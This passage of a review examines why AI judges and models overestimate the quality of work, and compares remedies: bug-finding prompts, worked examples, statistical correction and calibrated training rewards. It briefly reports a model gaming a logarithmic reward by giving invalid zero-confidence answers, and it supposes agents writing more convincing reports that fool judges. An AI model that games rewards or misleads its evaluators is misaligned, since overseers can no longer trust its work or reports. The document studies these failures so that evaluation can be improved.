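Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failing patches than for passing ones, which suggests that the search found real faults, as it did with the OpenLibrary patch. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Even with the better prompt, both models had worse Brier scores (0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude) than they would have had by always giving the true success rate as their estimate. The bug-finding reviews also cost more, at $0.52 a patch instead of $0.23.

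Improving discrimination can make the bias worse. Kaddour and colleagues combined each model's estimates from before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two reduced the overestimation but left AUROC about the same as for the estimate made after the work. Taking the higher raised AUROC to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude but inflated the estimates further. A developer who chose the method with the smallest bias would therefore have passed over the one that ranked patches best, though these differences may be due to chance.

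### Warnings and worked examples

Warning a model about the bias seems to do less than asking it to find faults. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, to 46.0. Adding one discouraging sentence about the case, such as one about a company's rising costs, lowered estimates by 7 to 10 points.

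Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the warning removed about a third of the model's Skew of +10. But a model that followed the warning would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure, which could leave Skew unchanged. If it lowered both estimates by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2 without the model becoming any less optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama don't report the two changes separately, so their results can't show whether the warning worked.

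Warnings may fail because the judge detects the relevant features but weighs them badly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that praised a piece of code for following the usual style and naming conventions and gave it 4 out of 5, where a human gave it 2. The paper argues that telling such a judge to be attentive won't help, because it puts too much weight on tidy code and too little on what the code will do when it runs.

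Worked examples can show a judge which faults matter. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 335 edited charts, about half of them faulty. Each judge saw the original chart, the requested change and the result, and was supposed to accept the result only if the change was right and everything else was intact. Although the prompt called the model a strict judge, one model accepted 72% of the faulty charts when it was given no examples. The table shows the percentage of faulty charts that each of five judges accepted.

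| Judge | Accepted, no examples | Accepted, four examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.0 | 15.7 | −20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.4 | 17.5 | −12.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.1 | 67.8 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.4 | 41.9 | −3.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 67.4 | 68.0 | +0.6 |

The examples made a large difference for Gemini and GPT-5.2 but did little for the other three judges. Wu and colleagues don't report how many good charts the judges accepted after seeing the examples, so the judges may simply have become stricter. Without examples, Gemini accepted 95.1% of the good charts. If both error rates count equally, the extra wrong rejections would outweigh the gain once acceptance with examples fell below 74.8%. For GPT-5.2, the break-even point is 77.8%.

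The verdicts attached to the examples could also matter, as they did in the experiment with answers about videos. In that experiment, a prompt with mostly rejections left the judge close to the human rates, so adding rejections won't necessarily make a judge stricter.

### Correcting the reported rate

When developers only need to know what share of work is good, they can leave the judge as it is and correct its total. Lee and colleagues do this by inverting the formula for a judge's errors, using a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

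true rate = (reported rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

As before, q1 is the share of good work that the judge passes and q0 is the share of bad work that it rejects. The judge in the earlier example had q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.5, and passed 64% of a batch in which 35% of the work was good. The formula recovers the true rate:

(0.64 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.4 = 0.35

In practice, people have to label a calibration sample to estimate q0 and q1. Lee and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini judging how often six models beat their rivals. They used 10% of the human votes for calibration and repeated the test with 100 random splits. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models.

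Correcting the total doesn't identify which individual verdicts are wrong. Of every 64 pieces that the example judge passes, about 32 are bad. The method is therefore suitable for reporting benchmark results but not for deciding which code to release.

The correction also breaks down when the judge barely distinguishes good items from bad ones. The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is then close to zero, so small errors in the reported rate become large errors in the corrected rate. For GPT-4o-mini's scores of conference papers, the denominator is only about 0.043. A reported rate of 97.4% gives the right corrected rate, 40%, but a reported rate one percentage point lower gives 16%, and one point higher gives 63%.

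Correcting even a better judge requires a large calibration sample. If people label 100 good and 100 bad pieces for the example judge, the corrected rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 17 points, however many pieces the judge then scores. If people instead labelled 200 pieces chosen at random from the batch and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points. When half the work is good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad work, it must be right about 85% of the time before correcting its verdicts works better than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena data and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini reached the required accuracy on an easier benchmark. However, the same calibration sample can be used to correct many later batches.

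Reusing a sample is safe if only the share of good work changes, because q0 and q1 describe bad and good work separately, but it is unsafe if the work becomes harder to judge. In Sun and colleagues' tests of computer-use agents, even the best judges passed a much larger share of failures in the hard set. Suppose agents learn to write more convincing reports, so that the example judge's q0 falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If 35% of the work is still good, the judge will pass 77% of all work. A correction based on the old error rates gives (0.77 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.4, or about 68%, nearly twice the true rate.

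### Changing what training rewards

An alternative to adjusting models' answers is to train the models to be more accurate. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour confident answers, and tested two ways of removing that preference. PPO-M adds confidence ratings to the examples used to train the reward model, so that it learns to reward high confidence only when the answer is good. PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged but adjusts its scores during training, rewarding confidence in answers that score above the recent average and penalising it in answers that score below.

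Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using six datasets. Ordinary preference training made calibration worse than it was after training on demonstrations. Both new methods lowered the calibration error and made the models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with similar or higher accuracy. A uniform reduction in confidence would have left that separation unchanged.

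When a program can check the answer, developers can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer along with a probability that it is right, and use the reward

reward = correctness − (stated probability − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 35% chance of being right. If it gives a probability of 35%, its average reward is about 0.12. If it gives 73%, the average is about −0.02. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.35 in both cases, so the model would have no reason to be honest about its chances.

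*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but it has no upper limit and can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. In the example, the model would average about −0.30 for an honest attempt under this penalty, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a simple test task, where the model with the logarithmic penalty gave invalid answers with zero confidence and its accuracy fell to 0. With the squared penalty, it got 34.4% right and had a calibration error of only 0.02.

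These methods improve a model's confidence in its own answers. They might also make it a better judge of other people's work, but these experiments didn't test that. Training a model to criticise can even make it more lenient. LLaVA-Critic-R1, one of the judges in *ChartJudgeBench*, accepted 72.2% of edited charts, while its base model accepted 48.7%. It accepted more of the good charts (77% instead of 56%) but rejected fewer of the bad ones (33% instead of 59%), so the training made it accept more charts without making it better at telling good from bad.

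Zhou and colleagues had more success with a related problem, judges that prefer an answer because it is long, assertive or cheerful. They wrote wrong answers with these features and rewarded judges for choosing the better answer. Before training, the features reversed 26.9% of the correct verdicts of a judge based on Qwen2.5 7B. Ordinary judge training reduced this to 20.7%, and training with the misleading answers reduced it to 10.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs was 72.1%, about the same as before training. But these judges chose between two answers, so the test can't show whether they would approve too much bad work when judging one piece at a time.

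### When judges become too harsh

Making a judge stricter can lose more by rejecting good work than it gains by rejecting bad work. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of models trained on AI judges' verdicts, gives a lower limit for how much good work is rejected. If a share R of the answers are right and the judge accepts a smaller share A, it must reject at least 1 − A/R of the right answers, however skilled it is. For example, if half the answers are right and the judge accepts 35% of all answers, it must reject at least 30% of the right ones.

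Real judges reject more right answers than this minimum, sometimes even when they can answer the question themselves. When the researchers asked a Qwen judge the quiz questions directly, it correctly answered most of those where it had rejected a right answer. The researchers also found that changing the judge's prompt gave less control than changing the passing score. With the changed prompt, the judge still accepted 68% of one model's answers and 76% of another's.

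A harsh judge can still be about as useful a training reward as a lenient one. *Checking the Checkers* cites a reward model for mathematics that passed 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. It scores 0.59 on the earlier measure of training signal (the share of good work passed minus the share of bad work passed). A lenient judge from the same review, which passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, scores 0.50. The comparison is rough because the two judges were tested on different data.

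Training models with harsh rewards may cause other bad habits. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judges wrongly rejected from 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) to 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of well-supported citations. It warns that training on such verdicts could make models hedge too much or cite too little, but the study did not train any models to test this.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy may also have overcorrected. A judge that ignored irrelevant features would be equally accurate with and without them, but the trained judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs with misleading features added. Those features always made the worse answer look better, in both training and testing, so the judge may have learned to treat an assertive or cheerful answer as probably wrong. Testing it on pairs in which the better answer is the cheerful one would show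 whether it did.

A remedy that suits hard tasks can also be wrong for easy ones. With the bug-finding prompt, GPT-5.2 Codex gave patches an average 61% chance of working, when 35% of them worked. If it gave similar estimates for a set of easy patches, 80% of which worked, it would be 19 points too pessimistic. Similarly, the strict grading prompt helped some models on the machine-learning exam but none on the computer-vision exam. Any remedy that makes code reviewers stricter would also be a poor choice for those that already reject many correct programs, like the ones Jin and Chen tested.

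### What each account implies

If preference training makes models favourable in general, the error should be about the same for good and bad work. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would then remove most of the error, except where scores had reached the top of the scale. A better reward in training would also prevent the error. Leng and colleagues showed that changing the reward can reduce overconfidence, though only in a model's own answers.

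If models are lenient because they can't tell weak work from strong, a deduction from their scores will correct the average but won't identify the bad work. In that case, the judge needs more skill or more evidence, such as test results or access to the files that an agent changed. Looking for bugs should help only judges that can find them. The worked examples helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 most, which fits this account because they were already the most accurate of the five judges on edited charts. But stronger models may also be better at following any instruction to be strict.

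If the direction of the bias depends on the task and wording, changing the prompt may be the easiest remedy, but its effect on one task won't reliably predict its effect on another. Developers would need labelled work from each kind of task, judged with the same prompt, to choose a remedy or correct a reported rate.

Researchers could compare these predictions by giving the same judges good and bad work from several tasks, then trying a fixed deduction from their scores, a bug-finding prompt and access to test results. They would need to report how each remedy changed the share of bad work the judges passed and the share of good work they rejected.
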